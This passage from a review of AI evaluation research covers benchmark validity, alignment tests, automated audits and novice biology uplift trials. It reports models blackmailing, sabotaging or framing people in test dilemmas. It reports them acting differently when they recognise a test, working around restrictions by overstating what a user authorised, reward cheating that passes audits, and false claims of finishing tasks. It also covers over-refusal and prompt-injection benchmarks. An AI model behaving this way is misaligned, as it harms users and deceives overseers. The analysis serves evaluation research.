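These averages hide a difference between models that matters for safety. In the preprint's results for each model, the score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while the score for OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. This means that in about three of every ten comparisons, the program gave better odds of a correct answer to the item that o1 got wrong. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard items and gaps in the combinations of demands that their benchmarks cover. A developer who wants to know whether its newest model can do something dangerous also has a strong model and an unfamiliar task.

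ADeLe has other limits. It covers only text, so it has no rubric for handling a pipette or reading a gel. It rates abilities, not propensities, although Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales for safety and values. None of the 20 benchmarks is a dangerous-capability evaluation. The closest is probably a chemistry benchmark in which models predict the products of reactions. These results therefore don't show how well ADeLe would predict success on the steps of a real threat model.

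Evaluators could still use the method to rate the demands of a bottleneck step and check whether their test items reach the same levels. This would also help with a problem Zhou and colleagues point out, that safety evaluators speak of capability "levels" that nobody has put on a defined scale.

### What benchmark papers report

Reading benchmark papers gives less detail about individual test items but covers far more tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of the irrelevant ones. A team of 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, they answered 21 questions about what the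 benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching marks an answer right only if it is identical to the answer key. About 81% of the benchmarks used it for at least part of the score, and 41% used nothing else. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half of the papers (53%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

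Benchmarks built from convenient sources of questions can have gaps that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built from a mathematics exam that pupils sit without a calculator. The exam is hard for people, but the examiners will have chosen numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could therefore do very well and still make mistakes in arithmetic with larger numbers, which is difficult for language models.

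When two of the expert readers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between percentages mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Many of the tests behind release decisions are probably of this kind, and they could be better or worse than the peer-reviewed ones.

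*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 170 (81%) test only for risks their makers already knew about, using prompts fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new versions of known problems, for example by automatically rewriting prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards. Only two had a design that could reveal an unexpected kind of failure.

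Most of these benchmarks also treat all failures alike. In 79% of them, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass, so insulting a user and explaining how to make a nerve agent each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their method. Also, 68% test single exchanges, although people who want something harmful from a model can keep asking.

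Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. They also define safety broadly, so the 210 benchmarks include tests for bias and toxic language as well as for help with weapons. Their results therefore can't show how common each flaw is among dangerous-capability evaluations, but they do show that a typical published safety benchmark measures how often a model fails on a list of known prompts, which is only a small part of what a risk estimate needs.

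### Saturation and cheap difficulty

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how often benchmarks become saturated. They took 60 text benchmarks and compared the best score on each (s₁) with the fifth-best (s₅), using the formulas

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here n is the number of items and SE is the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. S is close to 1 when the five best models' scores are close together compared with this uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues counted saturation as high when S was at least 0.7, which was true of 29 of the 60 benchmarks. For 14 of those, S was at least 0.9.

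The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on one choice in the formula. Statisticians would normally divide by the number of items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. For a benchmark with 400 items, a top score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 86%, their formula gives an S of 0.86, which counts as high saturation, while dividing by n gives 0.05, which counts as low. When they tried dividing by n on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated remained similar. The index also measures only how close the top models' scores are, so five models that all score 30% would make a benchmark look saturated even though they fail most of it.

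Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, conclude from these results that saturation makes small differences in score less meaningful but does not prove that a benchmark is invalid. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be good news. If a benchmark is a valid test of a task and every model gets nearly full marks, the models have probably mastered the task.

Benchmark makers may react to saturation by adding whatever kind of difficulty is easiest to write and score. They could bundle ten easy questions into one, add answer options, or ask about more obscure facts with one-word answers. Making a safety test harder in these ways would lower scores without bringing the test any closer to a real harm.

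The audits support parts of this account. Cheap scoring is very common, as the figures on exact matching show, and Bean and colleagues note that free-text answers are more realistic but cost more to evaluate. About 43% of the benchmarks in their review reused data from earlier ones. Yu and colleagues write that the usual safety prompts are "optimized for ease of measurement". The ADeLe researchers excluded benchmarks on which models such as GPT-4 scored above 75%, but they also chose material partly for ease of measurement, excluding tasks with long answers or several correct ones because automatic graders handle these less reliably.

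None of these studies shows that saturation causes benchmark makers to choose kinds of difficulty that are easy to produce. Akhtar and colleagues did not study how makers respond when a benchmark saturates, and Bean and colleagues did not compare benchmarks with the ones they replaced. Exact answers are also objective and easy for others to check, which gives makers reason to prefer them even without saturation.

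The data on what delays saturation are also ambiguous. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options, so a maker who only wants a longer-lasting benchmark has little reason to pay for the more expensive open-ended format. Benchmarks assembled by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age, which would give makers a reason to spend more, though this result is uncertain because the types of benchmark differed in age. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

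Benchmark makers can also add the right kind of difficulty. According to the ADeLe ratings, the hard half of OlymMATH demands more reasoning than the easy half and about the same amount of everything else. The DeepSeek model's score fell from 61.8% on the easy half to 13.3% on the hard half because the problems required more of what the benchmark is meant to measure. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, some of the apparent difficulty came from incorrect scoring instead. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

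Benchmark makers may be making their tests harder in whatever ways are easiest for them, but for now this is a plausible guess. One way to test it would be to rate successive versions of the same benchmarks with ADeLe's rubrics. If volume and unfamiliarity rose from version to version while the demand for the intended ability stayed flat, that would be good evidence for the guess.

### Estimating validity from the scores

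Researchers can also look for evidence of validity in the scores themselves. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three influential accounts of validity. Under one, Messick and Kane's, researchers assess the evidence for a particular interpretation of a score. Under another, the nomological account, they start from a theory of how different abilities relate and check whether test scores correlate as the theory predicts.

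*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis at Oxford, analyzes the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. In a standard factor analysis, which explains scores by a few hidden abilities, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. It correlated with model size, measured by number of parameters. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for size and that analysts have mistaken it for a general ability.

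Kearns therefore built a model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn determine the scores, with some error. The model also allows for guessing and for scores levelling off near 100%. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, common sense and short chains of reasoning, and keeping track of changes over many steps.

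This result does not quite show that size produced the dominant factor, because the new model both accounts for size and corrects for guessing and levelling off. Kearns also fitted a version that makes the corrections but ignores size. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before, so correcting the scores was enough to break up the dominant factor. The apparent strength of a general factor in AI abilities thus depends partly on how analysts treat very low and very high scores.

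Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. All the tasks were multiple-choice and rather artificial. The thesis shows how researchers might estimate validity from data, but they cannot yet use its results to decide which benchmarks to trust.

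The simplest version of this idea for safety tests would be to check whether two tests of the same tendency, such as deception, rank models in the same order. If they don't, at least one is measuring something else.

### From a flawed test to a misstated risk

Audits of AI benchmarks can find flaws in a test's design, but they can't show how far its scores misstate the risk. In the same way, an inspector could correctly report that the written driving test has too many questions about fire hydrants and none that show how someone drives at night, but couldn't tell from this how many dangerous drivers had passed.

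Flaws in a benchmark can bias its scores in opposite directions. Bundling many questions into each item makes a model look weaker, while using questions that appear in its training data makes it look stronger. A test with both flaws could give a roughly accurate score by luck, and an auditor couldn't tell that from the number of flaws alone.

A test score is only one part of a risk estimate. Yu and colleagues roughly estimate how much copyright lawsuits might cost a medium-sized company that offers a chatbot. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo gave in to 0.6% of attempts to make it reproduce copyrighted material. They multiplied this rate by the share of queries that are such attempts (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.6 million) and the average damages (about $32,000). The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. With the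 same benchmark score, a much larger platform or much higher damages would make the estimate a hundred to a thousand times as large.

They found a similar gap when they tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as great for the OpenAI model. This is mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers who use AI for such advice and Claude only 3%. An audit of the test items would have missed this difference in use. The harm figures are estimates of exposure, not counts of teenagers who came to harm, and they also depend on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for this kind of help.

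## Comparing alignment benchmarks on the same models

A test of an ability is harder if it requires more of that ability. Alignment evaluations measure tendencies, and it is less clear what would make them harder, because more of a tendency is not always better. A chatbot that refuses every request will pass any test of whether it refuses to help criminals, but it will also refuse to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is dangerous.

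### Too much and too little

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of test results that allows for this. Each item has a range of acceptable levels of a tendency, and a test taker is likely to succeed only if its level falls within that range. In the paper's example, the test taker chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these options are worth $10, $15 and $5 respectively. A test taker that dislikes risk too much takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500.

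The chance of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and a is the steepness of the curve at its edges. A is a scaling factor that makes P equal to 1 in the middle of the band. The first σ term is the ability curve from item response theory, which only rises. The second is its mirror image and falls as θ passes the upper limit. If an item has no upper limit, the second term is always 1 and only the ability curve remains.

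In the gambling example, the band runs from −3 to 1, on a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk. With a steepness of 1.65, P is 1 at the middle of the band (−1), 0.90 at 0, 0.54 at the upper limit (1) and 0.04 at 3. An ability curve with the same lower limit would be above 0.99 at 1 and keep rising.

Narrowing the band makes an item harder for everyone who is not close to the middle. Suppose a test taker who likes red must choose between a red pot holding $100 and a blue pot holding more. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if it holds $101, a slight preference is enough. Moving the band makes the item harder for some test takers and easier for others. For some tendencies, only one limit matters. No amount of blackmail is acceptable, for example, so a harder test of blackmail presumably has a stronger temptation.

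To test the model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics for four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. A language model used the rubrics to rate the band for each item. The researchers then instructed twelve models to show each tendency at seven strengths. For most pairs of model and tendency, the correlation between the instructed and estimated strength was at least 0.9. Exceptions included a model whose estimated introversion hardly changed (a correlation of 0.12).

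They also found that adding ratings of these tendencies to ADeLe's 18 demand ratings slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would answer correctly. On a set of questions, half of which had no answer in the supplied text, the average prediction score rose from about 0.68 to 0.69, where guessing would score 0.5. On other benchmarks that the prediction program had not seen, the gain was about 0.02. None of the four tendencies is an obvious source of catastrophe, and the researchers leave long agent tasks, where they expect tendencies to matter more, to future work.

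### Safety scores and general capability

A safety benchmark may also mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this worry in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety.

One study combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, the weighted sum that captured the most variation (71%). It then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability. Two alignment benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks correlated at 0.68 on average, so these two looked much like capability benchmarks. Both measure which answers people prefer, or which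 ones a language model predicts they will prefer. People like competent answers, so the result is not very surprising, and it is weak evidence about tests of whether a model deceives its user.

A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability. A model that cannot follow a company's accounts will not notice a fraudulent payment in them, so a good test of noticing fraud should favour more capable models. If those models do notice more fraud, their users are safer. But the correlation undermines the claim that a developer's safety work produced the improvement. This is an example of Kane's point that a score can be valid for one use and not for another. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Scores assigned by coin toss would not correlate with capability either.

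In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, then checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations that were close to zero or negative.

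Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, scoring method was a better predictor than subject of which ones ranked models similarly. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-text answers tended to produce similar rankings even when they were supposed to measure different things.

Desai and colleagues also looked at individual benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

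Models that ranked higher on refusal benchmarks tended to rank worse on benchmarks of over-refusal, which is turning down harmless requests. The band model would predict this if many models differ mainly in how cautious they are. A developer who tracked only refusal would keep seeing improvement after the model had become too cautious to be useful.

### One safety score in place of another

A developer choosing a model to run as an agent might compare candidates on a single safety benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of benchmark matters. They ran four benchmarks, with the official code and scoring, on up to 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024 and 2025.

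In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when a user asks for it. Only five models had AgentDojo results, so the main comparison covers the other three benchmarks and 18 models. The table shows four of these models. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

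| Model | R-Judge (harmless records correctly cleared) | InjecAgent (attacks resisted) | AgentHarm (harmful work not completed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has the best AgentHarm score and the worst R-Judge score. Its limited ability may explain part of this, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into random halves and got very similar results from the two halves, so the choice of items probably does not explain the disagreement between benchmarks.

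R-Judge's correlation with general capability depends on which score is used. Specificity is the share of harmless records that a model correctly clears, and balanced accuracy is the average of that share and the share of unsafe records that it catches. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while specificity, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16.

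Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a trade-off that disappeared when they included more models. Among the first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, as if models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour were more willing to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 0.85 correlation between specificity and MMLU among the first nine models was just as misleading.

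### The score for always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines recall, the share of unsafe records that a model flags, and precision, the share of flagged records that are unsafe.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It flags every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply the proportion of unsafe records in the benchmark, π. Its score is therefore

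F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Models that behave very differently can also get nearly the same F1. OpenAI's o3-mini clears 97% of the harmless records and has an F1 of 0.702. Its balanced accuracy is 0.76, which implies that it catches about 55% of the unsafe records. Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly everything, so it catches almost all the unsafe records but clears only 4% of the harmless ones. These figures put its F1 at about 0.70 too. A developer who saw only F1 would think the two models equally good. Balanced accuracy separates them (0.76 against 0.52), and the program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.5 on it, the same as guessing.

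Harder records would not fix this. Replacing R-Judge's unsafe records with subtler ones would probably make models that read them do worse, but the program would still score 0.690.

### When disagreement is a problem

Wang and colleagues expected the benchmarks to disagree, and they do not conclude that any of them is invalid. Refusing a criminal's request is a different behaviour from ignoring a planted instruction in an email, so a model can do one well and the other badly. Reporting one of these scores as the model's overall safety is therefore misleading.

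In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, two tests of the same behaviour did agree. AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. After adjustment for scores on two knowledge tests, their correlation was 0.72, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm scores correlated much more weakly (0.13) with whether a model would blackmail someone or leak secrets in a fictional scenario.

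*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) shows how varied such tests are. It catalogues 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and sorts them partly by the source of the pressure to misbehave, which may be the user, text planted by an attacker, incentives built into the task or other agents. Only six test for dangerous tendencies in the model itself, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. Twenty-four measure safety without measuring usefulness, so a model that refused everything would look ideal.

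They also ran 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, a test of whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. The index of agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench, but every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded.

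This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ten of the 12 models resisted every InjecAgent attack, so that benchmark was saturated. Three leading models resisted every InjecAgent attack but no AgentDojo attack, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. The attacks may differ enough to explain this, but such a complete reversal could also come from how the researchers set up one of the tests.

A more troubling possibility is that some tendencies are too unstable to measure in general. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zaman and colleagues tested six models for manipulation in six environments built on the same framework. The models' rankings in different environments had an average correlation of 0.055, and the researchers concluded that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. With only six models, each of these correlations is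 very uncertain. If the conclusion is right, though, evaluators would have to test how manipulative a model is in the setting where people will use it.

Agreement between benchmarks can also mislead. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* points out that two persuasion tests may rank models alike only because both partly measure general capability. In a large study with human participants, larger models lost most of their persuasive advantage once the researchers accounted for simple factors such as staying on topic.

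### Training on cases like the test

Correlations between benchmarks cannot show what happens to a score when a developer tries to improve it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic by training copies of a model in different ways. Their main test placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

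Researchers generated scenarios similar to an alignment test and trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation to misbehave. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

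A second kind of training data, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, looked quite different from the test. Training on it produced the same improvement on the test with about 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also did better than the others on an older version of Anthropic's alignment audit.

Two models can therefore have almost the same test score and behave differently elsewhere, depending on how the developer trained them. Anthropic also saw this in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on scenarios like the test. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

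Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Similarly, a learner who has practised the examiner's route may pass the driving test and still be dangerous on other roads. A harder route would not help for long if learners could practise that one too. The experiments are limited because the audits are also tests, built by the same company, and cannot show directly how the models behave in real use.

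### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results can overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with and without an extra layer of safeguards, describes a case where the model recognised that testers wanted to see whether it would take an unauthorised action, and took it anyway. It may have reasoned that nothing real was at stake. Kutasov and colleagues suspect something similar in their dilemmas, where Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and act like a fictional AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

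Testers can look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this can miss it. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.1 and found that it sometimes recognised a test without writing that down.

Much of Anthropic's evidence about alignment comes from an automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, describes how one AI model investigates another, the target, in about 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigator can write the target's instructions, play the user, invent the results of the target's actions and rewind the conversation. A third model then scores the target's behaviour on about 30 scales. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on this audit. Mythos 5.1 later did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet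 5.

A better audit score does not necessarily mean less risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The company rates the risk from Mythos 5.1 one step higher, as low, even though Mythos 5.1 did better on the audit. Capability is probably part of the reason, since Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 better than its earlier models at acting covertly.

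The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists seven blind spots of the audit. The scenarios and the simulated computer systems are not fully realistic, which makes it easier for a model to recognise the test. The audit also leaves out very long tasks, groups of agents working together, impossible tasks, behaviour that changes with the language of the conversation, and what a model does after someone has jailbroken it. Some of these conditions are common in ordinary work, and an impossible task gives an agent an obvious reason to cheat or pretend that it has finished.

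Another weakness is that the investigator and the judge in this audit were both Mythos 5, a close relative of the model under test, and related models may miss the same things. A model that had learned to cheat for reward during training also passed Anthropic's automated alignment assessments, with a slightly better overall score than before.

Other tests do not always confirm the audit's results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it has completed a task. But on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, Mythos 5.1 stayed honest 85% of the time, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. A developer who reported only one of these honesty results would give a misleading picture.

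An audit of this size can also miss rare behaviour. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. If audit sessions resembled ordinary use, 2,300 of them would have at most a 21% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. The real chance is probably higher because the audit's scenarios are meant to provoke misbehaviour, but how much higher depends on how well they imitate the situations in which the behaviour occurs.

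## Trials that compare test scores with what people achieve

Comparing two tests can only show whether they agree. To find out whether a high score means more danger, researchers have to measure what people achieve with a model's help. They have done this mostly in biology, where models began to outscore experts in 2025.

### A test on which models beat virologists

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses, such as how to work out why an experiment failed. Each question lists several statements, and a test taker gets credit only for choosing every true statement and no false ones. Most questions include an image.

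*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the leading model scored 43.8%. That model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of the experts, according to a post by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reports that its Claude models went from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year.

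The marking rule may make the gap look wider than it is. If each question had seven statements and a test taker judged each one independently, someone who was right about 81% of the statements would get about 23% of the questions right, and someone who was right about 89% would get 44%. A score twice as high as the experts' could therefore come from a fairly small advantage on each statement. The ADeLe researchers describe the same bundling effect in other benchmarks.

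The test also excludes explicitly hazardous material and requires no hands-on work. In each question, an expert has already described the problem in the right vocabulary and picked out the relevant details, which a beginner in a laboratory would have to do alone. A high score therefore doesn't show that a novice could get the knowledge out of the model and use it.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that question. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Luca Righetti, whose 2024 essay called for a trial of this kind, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

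The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

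The trial had five tasks. Three of them, the "core" tasks, together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that is harmless enough for this purpose because it cannot replicate on its own.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
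| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 63% of the other group, a significant difference. This comparison is less trustworthy because leaving out dropouts can make the two groups less alike.

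Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who never starts a task fails every step in it. The pattern still suggests that AI helped people start the tasks and get further in them, even if it did not help them finish.

The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to all the tasks together, starting from a range of plausible effects and updating it with the results. The model used tasks with many successes to inform the estimates for tasks with few, and it allowed for differences in participants' ability. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis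 after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it is better treated as a best guess than as a test of whether AI helps.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group could use several models, so YouTube may not have helped more than all of them combined. But between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's opinion of how much AI was helping fell, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

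### Similar models, on a screen

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices tasks they could do entirely on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding problems, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

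Here AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across eight sets of tasks, or to about 3.5 times its original level. The 4.16-fold increase that Zhang and colleagues report is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. That is above the experts' 22.2%, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. On the other set, which consisted of long virology problems, novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. AI probably didn't help there because the researchers gave both groups the scientific paper that the problems were based on. If so, AI helped on the other sets mainly by finding the right knowledge, and it added little when novices already had the key paper. But the evidence for this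 is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and models sometimes refused to answer.

Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The gap between a threefold gain on screen and no clear gain in the laboratory therefore probably comes mostly from the tasks and from how people used the help, rather than from which models they had.

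### Where the advantage went

The usual explanation for the gap between test scores and what people achieve is that the work requires hands-on skill. Watching someone do a delicate job teaches things that a page of text does not, which fits the participants' preference for YouTube. In early sessions for a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines did not have.

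Hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation, though, because the results for individual tasks don't fit it well. Experts had expected beginners to find cell culture difficult because it depends on careful technique and a trained eye. But more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most on this task. Molecular cloning depends much more on working out a correct design, which seems suited to a language model, but the AI group did slightly worse on it. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

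Cloning also seems to have been the bottleneck. The percentages imply that about 14 people in the AI group and nine in the internet group produced the virus, but only four and five of them, respectively, completed all the core tasks. Nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, so the others must have failed to complete cloning. These numbers are too small to show that AI held people back, but they suggest that novices were stopped partly by intellectual work that the models of 2025 did badly, and that better models could remove that obstacle even if novices' manual lab skills didn't improve.

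Mistakes can also waste more time in a laboratory than on a test, where a wrong answer affects only one question. Someone who chooses the wrong material may lose several days of work and discover the mistake only at the end.

People also don't always make good use of a model's help. In the on-screen study, models alone often outscored novices who could consult the same kind of models. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%, although they could have copied the model's answers. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam posted online, so the novices' higher score may not reflect good use of the models.

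In the laboratory trial, people in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture, which is an obvious way to ask what is wrong with a dish of cells. Those who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture, though this is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

### A parallel from medicine

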